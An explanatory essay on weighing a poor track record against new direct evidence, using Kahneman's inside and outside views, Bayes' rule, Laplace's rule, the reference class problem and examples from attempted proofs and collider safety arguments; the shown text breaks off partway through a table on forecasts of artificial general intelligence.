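# How much a poor track record should count against a new argument

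## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

People often judge a new argument partly by a *track record*, which is the set of outcomes of earlier arguments or predictions of the same kind. Someone who hears that a new machine will put most people out of work may reply that people said the same of earlier machines and were wrong. Investors reply this way to promises of an endless boom, and mathematicians to yet another claimed proof of a famous conjecture. But the new argument usually comes with *direct evidence*, which is evidence about the case itself, such as the design of the machine or the steps of the proof. The person making the argument can fairly ask others to look at that evidence. The problem is how much the earlier failures should still lower anyone's confidence in the new argument.

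In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a case from the 1970s in which the two gave very different answers. He had put together a team to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked every member to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert in curriculum development, whose own estimate was in that range, how other teams had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox said, with some embarrassment, that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could not think of one that had finished in less than seven years or taken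 more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. The members debated this for a few minutes and carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later, by which time Kahneman had left and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used it.

The teams that Fox recalled make up a *reference class*, the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one. A *base rate* is the share of cases in a reference class that turned out a given way. In Fox's class the base rate of giving up was about 40 percent, and the base rate of finishing within two and a half years was zero. The members had taken the *inside view*: they predicted from the details of their own project. Fox's figures offered the *outside view*, a prediction from the outcomes of similar cases. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky coined the two names, and Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid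 Choices and Bold Forecasts*, used the distinction to explain why people who make decisions are so often too optimistic. They tend to treat each problem as unique, and so they neglect the statistics of the past. (The phrase "outside view" has since picked up looser meanings, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* lists, but originally it meant little more than forecasting from a reference class.)

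Kahneman thinks the inside view went so wrong partly because the team extrapolated from the chapters it had already written, which were easier than the rest, at a time when its commitment was probably at its peak. Then came divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. Nobody could have planned for these particular events because each was unlikely, although it was very likely that something of the sort would happen. The other teams had presumably met with misfortunes of their own, and the figures Fox remembered already included the time they lost. He could use those figures without knowing what had caused the delays. The main attraction of the outside view is that it includes the effects of causes no one has identified.

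Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast in this one case "surely a fluke" and says it should not count as evidence for the method. Fox's survey was also informal, based on cases he could recall during a meeting. Kahneman defends the more general claim that a well-chosen reference class will show roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the inside view is far from it.

### What a record of failure can show

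A poor record may consist of conclusions that turned out false, arguments that did not support their conclusions, or events that did not happen by the predicted date. People tend to treat these failures as the same, but they justify different doubts.

Kahneman's team was wrong about when it would finish its book. Its members had also assumed that they would finish, which turned out to be true, although they had never considered the risk that they might not. An observer who found no book after five years would have had excellent grounds for distrusting the team's next date, but much weaker grounds for concluding that the book would never appear. No team Fox could remember had finished that early, so even a team that would eventually succeed could be expected to have no book by then. Missed dates can count against the event itself, but only if the event is late by a better standard than the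 forecasters' own hopes.

The difference between a bad argument and a false conclusion is clearest in mathematics. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a simple family called trivial, lie on a single line in the complex plane. This is the Riemann hypothesis, and it matters because the zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Riemann set the search for a proof aside after "some quick unsuccessful attempts", and many people have failed since. Matthew Watkins's *proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis* lists dozens of attempts, including a one-page proof and several that draw on quantum mechanics. It even includes one by the eminent mathematician Michael Atiyah, who presented a "simple proof" at a conference in 2018. His proof relied on a function with certain properties, and the mathematics website The Aperiodical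 reported that many readers had concluded that no function could have them.

Yet the hypothesis is true. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a proof as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Everyone who had offered a faulty proof had therefore argued badly for a true conclusion. Watkins also lists several claimed disproofs, in which both the argument and the conclusion were wrong.

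A false conjecture can accumulate failed proofs just as a true one can. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, says roughly that if a polynomial map can be undone near every point, then another polynomial map undoes it everywhere. Mathematicians published a number of incomplete proofs of it before a counterexample appeared in 2026. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) works through the counterexample. The conjecture is false in three or more dimensions and still open in two. Before 2026, someone who knew only that many proofs had failed could not have told this conjecture from a true one with a similar record.

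Discrediting an argument does not by itself discredit its conclusion. Suppose that in 2015 a mathematician thought the Riemann hypothesis was 90 percent likely to be true, based on the zeros already computed and its links to other results. An unknown author then sent her a proof. The record of such proofs gave her strong reason to expect a mistake. If she found one, her confidence should have returned to about 90 percent. It should have dropped further only if the failure was surprising assuming the hypothesis was true, and it isn't surprising when a weak attempt on a very hard problem fails. Outside mathematics, people often move straight from "the earlier arguments for this were bad" to "this is false". That step requires a record of false conclusions, not just bad arguments.

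### Exception claims and their denials

Someone can accept that a record is poor and still hold that the new case will be different. This is an *exception claim*. Kahneman's team made one without noticing when it expected to finish in two and a half years, which no team known to Fox had done. The team was wrong, but some exception claims are right. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, began with the usual warning that such proofs appear every year and that almost all are wrong, and then added, "This one is different in two respects." Both differences were real and mattered in this case. The author was a serious number theorist, and a computer could check the proof.

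The opposite attitude, that nothing ever changes, also has a track record. A person who dismissed every announced proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have been right for more than three centuries. Andrew Wiles announced his proof in June 1993, and dismissing it seemed right again when an error was found that September. But after Wiles published a corrected proof in 1995, a person who still dismissed every proof would have been wrong.

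Either side of a dispute can therefore point to history. One person can cite people who wrongly said that this time was different, the other can cite experts who wrongly said that something could never happen, and both may be accurate. But they are mostly drawing on the same cases, because whenever an exception claim fails, whoever denied it was right. The useful information is how often each side has been right in similar cases, and a memorable mistake by either side is almost no evidence of that. For proofs of famous conjectures, the count heavily favours the doubters, although a doubter who allowed for no exceptions was bound to be wrong on the one occasion when somebody really had a proof.

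### Two extreme answers

A track record matters because readers overlook mistakes. A reader who never did could judge each argument on its merits alone. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. A reader who worked through it in 1885 and saw nothing wrong did have evidence in its favour, but probably less than she felt she had, because a proof with a subtle error would have looked the same to her. How far she should have trusted her own reading depended partly on how often proofs that looked sound had later turned out to be flawed. Kahneman's team was in much the same position, since nothing in its plan was visibly wrong.

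The other extreme is to ignore the direct evidence and rely only on the base rate. If everyone had done this, there would be no track records to cite, because track records are built from direct evidence. Some people read the claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, which is how mathematicians know that most of them were faulty. Watkins links to refutations of many of the entries on his list, and suggests that university lecturers set the more serious attempts as exercises, because those attempts may otherwise never receive serious attention.

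A rule that uses only the base rate also leads to the same conclusion about every member of the class. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that a second claimed proof, a human-written draft of 940 pages, appeared at almost the same time as Alpöge's, and that within hours readers using AI models were pointing out problems in it. Both claims followed the same long history of failure, so people could tell them apart only by examining them.

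Kahneman's own advice falls between the extremes and seems to have softened over time. In the 1993 paper, as the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes it, the outside view "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand". In his later account, Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point to be adjusted. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess at her height is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high-school basketball team, you raise the guess. Fox similarly took the figures for other teams and marked this one down a little. The starting point matters because people who begin with their own plan and add a few months for safety, as the more cautious members of the team probably did, will not arrive at seven years. The advice doesn't specify how large the adjustment should be. For the basketball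 player's mother it is a few inches, but a proof that a computer has checked line by line may justify setting the base rate almost entirely aside.

Anyone who wants to do better than the two extremes has to answer several questions, all of which the curriculum team would have faced. Was it the conclusions, the arguments or the dates that failed in the past? Which cases belong in the comparison? Fox thought of teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch, and including every group that ever wrote a textbook might have given more encouraging figures. Did he remember a fair sample of those teams, or mainly the ones whose troubles had struck him? Were the causes of their delays still likely to affect a new team? How strongly did the direct evidence favour the short estimate, given that a team heading for eight years of work could also have had an outline and two chapters after the first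 year? And how harmful would a mistake be in either direction? Kahneman believes that the team should have quit that day, because none of its members was willing to put six more years into a project with a 40 percent chance of failure. That judgment depends both on Fox's figures and on how much the book was worth to the team.

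## How a track record and direct evidence combine

Kahneman advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting, but he doesn't specify how far to adjust. Bayes' rule gives the answer from two numbers: the probability of the claim before the new evidence, which a track record helps to estimate, and how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. People mostly go wrong in choosing these numbers, often by counting the same fact twice.

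### Bayes' rule in odds

The rule is simplest when stated in *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance.

Write H for the claim and E for a piece of evidence. The probability that H is true and E turns up is P(H) × P(E | H), where P(E | H) means the probability of E if H is true. The probability that H is false and E turns up anyway is P(not H) × P(E | not H). Once E has turned up, these are the only two possibilities left, so the new odds are the first divided by the second:

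P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The posterior odds (those after the evidence) equal the prior odds (those before it) times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a positive medical test, this is the share of sick people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who do. In *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones, and a test that comes back positive for 90 percent of the sick and 30 percent of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a positive result raises the odds of being sick from 1:4 to 3:4. The patient then has a 3/7 chance of being sick, or about 43 percent, and is still more likely to be healthy.

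The prior and the likelihood ratio are separate factors, so people who disagree about the prior can still agree about the evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. An advocate and a doubter may give a new argument the same likelihood ratio and still reach very different conclusions, because only one of them based their prior on the track record.

### From a record to starting odds

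If people have made 20 claims of some kind and one was true, the raw frequency gives the next claim a 1 in 20 chance of being true. This method works poorly when the record is short. After three false claims out of three, the estimate would be zero, and no later evidence could raise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoided this by assuming that each case has the same unknown chance of success and that, before seeing any cases, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the probability that the next one succeeds is then (s + 1) / (n + 2). Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains the formula as adding two "virtual" observations, one success and one failure, to the real ones. One success in 20 cases gives 2/22, or 1/11, which is odds of 1:10.

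When a record contains no successes, the starting assumption matters much more. For a record of 0 in 20, Laplace's rule gives 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, in effect adds half a success and half a failure, and gives about 2.4 percent. A third prior adds nothing and gives zero. Statisticians call all three "noninformative", meaning that the answer is supposed to depend on the data rather than the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that when such priors disagree this much, nobody can call the result objective.

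The table adds a fourth starting point, equivalent to having seen one success in 100 earlier cases. Its last column gives the probability that a claim from the class with no successes is true after it has passed a strict test, which 90 percent of true claims and 1 percent of false claims pass.

| Starting assumption | After 1 success in 20 | After 0 in 20 | After 0 in 20 and a strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
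| Laplace | 9.1% | 4.5% | 81% |
| Jeffreys | 7.1% | 2.4% | 69% |
| Nothing added | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| One success in 100 | 1.7% | 0.8% | 43% |

Laplace's rule gives poor estimates when people know something about the subject before they start counting. It assigns a 50 percent chance to the first attempt, which is far too high for an amateur's proof of a famous conjecture, and 20 cases are too few to correct it. Winkler and colleagues discuss a dye for X-ray imaging that replaces one known to harm 15 patients in 10,000. None of the first 167 patients to receive the new dye is harmed. Laplace's rule puts the risk to the next patient at 1/169, about four times the risk from the old dye. With a prior centred on the old dye's risk, the estimate is 0.022 percent, about a seventh of the old dye's risk. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* warns that the rule does worst when background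 knowledge suggests that successes are rare and the period of observation has been short.

Davidson ran into the same trouble when he applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and as cheaply. Counting each year from 1956 to 2019 as a failed attempt, he got a 20 percent chance of success by 2036. He thought this was too high because the rule assumes an even chance of success in the first year. When he instead chose a first-year chance of 1 in 300, based on other ambitious technologies, the same record of failure gave only 4 percent. Measuring attempts by researchers' labour or computing power, rather than by years, raised the figure again, and his central estimate was 8 percent. He meant these numbers only as starting points, since he deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI systems had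 come to AGI.

The rule also treats the cases as separate attempts with the same chance of success. Twenty proofs that all rest on the same mistaken lemma are closer to one failure than to twenty. And the rule takes the list of cases as given, although whoever compiled it had to decide which cases were similar enough to include and may have heard mainly about the spectacular failures.

### Two updates from the same record

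If the odds that the new claim is true are 1:10, and it passes a test that 90 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones pass, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds become 3:10, and the probability that the claim is true becomes 3/13, or about 23 percent. For example, if 10 of 110 claims are true, nine of the true claims and 30 of the 100 false ones pass the test, so nine of the 39 claims that pass are true.

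If instead only 1 percent of false claims pass, nine true claims and one false one get through, so a claim that passes has a 90 percent probability of being true. True claims pass both tests equally often, so the whole difference comes from how often false ones pass. An advocate facing a poor record should therefore spend less effort showing that the argument has the features of a sound one, and more showing that unsound arguments rarely have those features.

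Odds of 1:10 are not hard to overcome. In the essay *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu points out that when he tells a stranger his name, the stranger will probably believe him at odds of 20:1 or better. The odds that a random person has that name are at best one in a million, so his statement must have had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. Since ordinary introductions can provide evidence that strong, a reader shouldn't assume that a poor record is almost impossible to overcome.

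But such ratios are easier to get in some situations than in others. A commenter on the essay, Marcello Herreshoff, imagines that one person in a thousand is an identity thief carrying a perfectly forged driving licence. Then no inspection of licences can make anyone more than 99.9 percent sure of a name. A test can make a very unlikely claim plausible and still be unable to make it much more certain, because some false claims will always pass. In disputes over track records, the false claims that matter are good imitations of true ones, and a test that easily weeds out crude imitations may do little against them.

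The share of false claims that pass is also hard to estimate when it is small. James Smith, who co-wrote the paper on zero numerators, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. None of the roughly 13,000 babies screened before her had tested positive. If that meant false positives never happened, she certainly had the disorder. A cautious upper limit for the false-positive rate would have put her chance of having it at 1.8 percent. Using what experts knew about such tests, Winkler and colleagues settled on an average estimate of 1 in 14,000 for the false-positive rate, which put her chance at 5.3 percent. They conclude that a cautious input can make the final answer less cautious, since the high false-positive rate made a serious illness look less likely. Similarly, whether it is safe to assume the worst about a new argument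 depends on what the argument is about.

### Counting the same fact twice

Suppose all 20 claims in the record convinced intelligent readers before 19 of them turned out to be false. The base rate is then already the success rate of convincing claims, so the odds of a new claim are still 1:10 after a reader finds the argument for it convincing. If she triples those odds because the argument convinced her, she uses the same fact twice, since she compared the claim with the others partly because it was convincing and now treats it as an exception for the same reason.

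False claims in this class are as convincing as true ones, so being convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that a new claim is true. Only evidence that was less common among the past failures than among the successes can raise those odds. If the record had covered every claim that anyone made, including many that fooled nobody, persuasiveness might well have separated the true claims from the false. A reader needs to know how many of the past failures had a given feature before treating it as evidence for a new argument.

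Doubters can make the same mistake by lowering the starting odds because of the record and then dismissing a successful test on the grounds that claims of this kind always fail. The odds of 1:10 already include those failures. The failures are a reason to distrust the test only if earlier false claims passed it or a very similar one.

Pieces of evidence can overlap with each other as well as with the track record. If two independent tests each have a likelihood ratio of 3, the first raises odds of 1:10 to 3:10, a probability of 23 percent, and the second raises them to 9:10, or 47 percent. If the second test only repeats the first, as when two reviewers rely on the same summary, the probability stays at 23 percent. In the discussion after Xu's essay, the data scientist Satvik Beri said a major cause of overconfidence is that people add up many small pieces of information and ignore the correlations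 between them.

The blogger Scott Alexander extends the point about persuasiveness in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose *Ages in Chaos* rewrites ancient history, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on. He escaped this cycle by reading other fringe authors, who all seemed to have nearly proved theories that contradicted each other. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. At least some of the arguments that had convinced him were therefore wrong, and he concluded that in ancient history his own sense of being convinced was worthless. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe. He adds that Bayes' rule requires him to stick with his prior if false arguments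 sound as convincing as true ones.

That is correct, but it doesn't justify everything he concludes from it. Alexander also writes that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it gives no reason to lower them to zero. The ratio also depends on the reader, since an archaeologist who can check Velikovsky's dates will tell good arguments from bad ones far better than a teenager can. Alexander largely accepts this, since he trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and makes an exception for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is even glad that some people lack his caution, because only they can discover that a belief everyone holds is wrong.

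Recent experiments with AI models suggest that his worry applies to more than pseudohistory. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 text conversations in which a model or a human tried to persuade someone. On ten British policy questions, the models shifted opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters had chosen the questions themselves, done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, models increased donations to Save the Children, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

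The models' advantage seems to have come mainly from volume. When the researchers held them to human message lengths and typing speeds, their lead over the debaters, who had by then had extra coaching, disappeared. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's information was inaccurate. So the same position became more convincing when its advocate could write faster, though writing speed has no bearing on whether a position is right. The models' effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later.

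Policy questions have no agreed correct answers, so these experiments can't show how often people are persuaded of true and false conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. In the first experiment, which used a model without its usual safeguards, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size was small enough to be chance. For someone who didn't know which side the model had been instructed to argue, a change in belief of typical size would have been almost no evidence about whether the theory was true.

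Very large changes of mind were more informative. When the model argued against a theory, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour. Since nearly all the theories were false, a shift that large was about 2.3 times as likely when the model argued for the true side, which would raise a probability of 9 percent (odds of 1:10) to about 19 percent. Persuasion also favoured the truth more when Costello and colleagues told a model to use only accurate claims. Its effect in favour of the theories dropped to 4.6 points, while its effect against them remained at 11. The model could still mislead people by choosing which true statements to mention. A reader who has checked every fact in an argument therefore has better evidence than one who finds it impressive, but she should still want to know what the author left out.

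### When the class may no longer apply

All of this takes it for granted that the new claim belongs with the old ones. Often that is what the dispute is about: the advocate accepts the record and says that whatever caused the earlier failures has gone. A reader who is unsure about this doesn't have to choose between using the record and throwing it away. She can work out the probability on each assumption and average the two, weighting each by how likely the assumption is. If S means that the old causes of failure still operate, then

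P(H) = P(S) × P(H | S) + P(not S) × P(H | not S)

Suppose she is 70 percent confident that the old causes still operate. If they do, she gives the claim a 9 percent chance based on its record, and if they do not, she gives it 80 percent based on the direct evidence. Her overall probability for the claim is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.8, or about 30 percent.

Of those 30 percentage points, 24 come from the possibility that the record no longer applies. Halving the base rate to 4.5 percent would lower the answer only to 27 percent. If she were 90 percent confident that the old causes still apply, instead of 70 percent, the answer would fall to 16 percent. In a dispute like this one, understanding why the old failures happened helps much more than counting them more carefully.

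New cases also change the mixture's estimate quickly. Suppose another claim, just like the new one and equally likely to have escaped the old causes, now fails. The chance of that failure was 91 percent if the old causes still operated and 20 percent if they did not. By Bayes' rule, her confidence that they still operate rises from 70 to 91 percent, and the estimate for the next claim falls from 30 percent to 15. A success would have raised it to 65 percent. Under Laplace's rule, one more failure after 20 cases lowers the estimate only from 9.1 percent to 8.7. Someone who argues that things have changed should therefore look closely at the first few results after the change.

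The 80 percent is usually the weakest estimate, because a claim can still be false when an old cause of failure is absent. A competent mathematician will avoid the blunders that invalidate most amateur proofs but may still make a subtler mistake. Anyone who estimates 80 percent needs direct evidence for it, and can't then use the same evidence again to update the 30 percent. The split into two possibilities is also crude, since some old causes may persist while others have disappeared. More terms would fix that but would require guessing more numbers. The 70 percent has to come from knowledge of what went wrong before.

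### When the argument may be flawed

A third calculation starts from doubts about the argument itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors may have made a mistake, so what they have really given is the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the figure that readers need is

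P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The same weighted average applies to a different doubt, whether the argument is flawed. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that it is, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if so. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the overall probability of catastrophe, a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be that the report was wrong.

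Track records help us estimate P(A), because the best guide to whether a careful argument has a hidden flaw is how often other careful arguments have had one. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives depended on it. In physics, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

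Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people worried that it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe, and one analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

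The experts had missed a gap in the argument. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noted that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. After Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, the experts' conclusion still held, and the new limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year.

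The worry about the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, was that it might create dangerous black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with several arguments. Any black holes should decay at once. Even if they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, in which case any danger would already be evident from the black holes that cosmic rays make. And if they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues approve of this structure because a mistake in one argument does not undermine the others. They are less willing to accept tiny probabilities. Giddings and Mangano's paper gave no overall probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke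 of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a probability that small, the first term of the formula is negligible, and the answer depends almost entirely on the chance of a mistake.

Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for flaws in a report should raise a risk estimate of one in a billion, even though a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, because there is hardly any room below such a small figure. This reasoning applies only to extreme figures. If a report puts a risk at 10 percent, the same allowance for error might make it 10.001 percent, a negligible change. Their own argument may also be flawed, but they point out that even a reader who thinks it 90 percent likely to be wrong should raise one in a billion to about one in ten million.

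The formula is hard to apply because it requires P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that for the CERN collider "we really have very little idea" what it is. In their first example they suppose it is one in a thousand, and the dramatic result depends on that assumption. If they had supposed one in a million, the answer would have been about two in a billion, only double the report's figure. A sensible value is usually the probability it was reasonable to give the event before anyone made the argument, which for a bizarre catastrophe may be very low or unknown. The formula also treats arguments as either sound or unsound, although many flawed ones are nearly right.

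In more ordinary cases, the same formula also separates the chance that an argument is bad from the chance that its conclusion is false. Suppose that one in eleven proofs of a certain kind is sound, and that a sound proof guarantees its conclusion. If mathematicians already consider a conjecture 90 percent likely, a new proof of this kind raises the probability to only about 91 percent (1/11 + (10/11) × 0.9). If they would otherwise rate the conjecture at 5 percent, the proof raises it to about 14 percent. Most mathematicians should therefore go on believing the first conjecture and doubting the second, even though both proofs have the same poor track record.

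## Deciding which arguments have the same form

To count past failures, we first have to decide which past cases are of the same kind as the new one. Suppose a virologist warns that a new virus could kill tens of millions of people, and a sceptic replies that people have been predicting disaster for centuries. The sceptic is grouping her with preachers who calculated the date of the Last Judgement from scripture. Her warning resembles theirs in predicting mass death, but it isn't obvious why their mistakes should count against her.

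### Kinds of sameness

Two arguments may have the same logical form, rest on the same premise, depend on the same causal mechanism, or merely sound alike. How much one argument's failure counts against the other depends on how they are alike.

The strictest standard is that two arguments have the same logical form. Suppose the virologist argues that if the virus spread through the air, hospitals would have clusters of cases, that they do, and that the virus therefore spreads through the air. A sceptic can refute this form with a single outbreak in which the clusters came from contaminated equipment instead. A deductive form is valid only if true premises never lead to a false conclusion, so one counterexample is enough, however many other arguments of that form had true conclusions. The counterexample shows only that clusters don't prove airborne spread, and they may still be good evidence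 for it, depending on how often they appear without it.

Every argument has more than one form. "All metals conduct electricity, copper is a metal, so copper conducts electricity" is valid, but it also has the looser form "A and B, therefore C", which has many counterexamples. So a critic has to show that the earlier argument shares the form the new one relies on.

When two arguments share a premise, the failure of one counts against the other only if that premise caused the failure. Kempe's faulty proof of the four colour theorem relied on swapping colours along chains of neighbouring regions. It failed because in one case he made two swaps at once, and the first could spoil the second. In the 1890 paper that exposed the mistake, Heawood used Kempe's swaps to prove that five colours are always enough. The 1976 proof that established the four colour theorem also built on Kempe's methods.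 Someone who rejected every argument that used Kempe's swaps would have rejected two good proofs.

Two plans that look quite different can also fail from the same cause. The divorces and trouble with bureaucracies that held up Kahneman's curriculum team could delay a team building a bridge. Conversely, a team writing a very similar textbook for a private publisher might avoid whatever part of the delay came from dealing with a ministry.

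Mere resemblance to failed arguments is much weaker evidence against a new one. The virologist and the preachers share a frightening conclusion, and frightening claims may spread further than the evidence for them deserves, so a listener has some reason to be careful about any alarming claim. But the preachers went wrong because they relied on scripture, which doesn't contain the date of the end of the world, and the virologist isn't relying on it.

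A resemblance can mislead even when statistics support it. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so a guess based on race alone might have been right more often than not. But the woman had ignored his clothes, which were a much better guide, since all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not.

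### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and the failure rate usually differs between them. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. An insurer who wants to know how likely Alice is to die within a year can look at women of her age, then at women of her age who smoke, and so on. He can't narrow the class to people exactly like Alice, because he would have nobody left to count.

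Reichenbach's rule doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. In a puzzle that Roth and Tolbert discuss, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 of them pay. Nine of the ten boy scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so the narrowest class contains nobody else. The probability that he got in without paying is 99 percent if we go by the whole crowd, 10 percent by the scouts, and 33 percent by the Canadians.

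In this example, the numbers show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven people, but only ten paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. If eleven people had paid, this deduction would fail and the puzzle would return. Still, it is worth checking whether the known facts already decide a case before arguing about which class it belongs to.

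*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem arises even if probabilities are degrees of belief rather than frequencies. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, Alfred's probability can be whatever fits a person's other beliefs. This avoids the problem but doesn't explain why anyone should rely on those beliefs when deciding what to do. If beliefs must also fit the known frequencies, we have to say which frequencies. Hájek finds similar trouble in the other main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats it as a physical tendency, since a thing's tendencies depend on what kind of thing we take it to be. He concludes that the problem affects every interpretation informative enough to guide belief.

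Hájek thinks part of the problem goes away if we treat all probabilities as conditional. Alfred has one probability of having paid given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian, and these don't contradict each other. But someone deciding whether to ask Alfred for his ticket still needs to know which one to use. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. A doctor may regard a patient's risk as a degree of belief about that patient, but she still has to decide which objective facts should determine it.

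With enough cases, a disagreement between two models can be tested. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that predict which patients will return within twelve weeks. Both look equally accurate on every class the hospital has checked, but for some group of patients, one predicts a risk of 10 percent and the other 30 percent. The hospital can treat that group as a new reference class and count how many patients came back. Whatever the result, at least one model must be wrong by 10 percentage points or more, and correcting it makes it more accurate overall. Roth and Tolbert describe a proof that repeating this procedure soon brings two such models into near agreement. In their example, the procedure needs roughly 34,000 records to bring the models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95 percent of patients.

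The procedure can't determine the risk for any one patient, as Roth and Tolbert stress. It also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the records. People arguing over a claimed proof or a warning about a new technology seldom have more than a few dozen earlier cases, and they often disagree about whether the new case comes from the same population.

### One forecast under four classes

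The choice of reference class can greatly affect a forecast. In Davidson's 2021 forecast of AGI, the probability of AGI by 2036 depended heavily on the chance of success in the first year of research, which he estimated from four reference classes.

In Davidson's model, if the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, it falls to 1/(N + n) after n years of failure. After 64 years of failure, the probability of success in the next 16 years, by 2036, is 16/(N + 79). The table applies this formula to each class.

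| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 at the lowest, 1/300 cautiously, 1/50 optimistically | 0.5%, 4.2% or 12% | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly informative |
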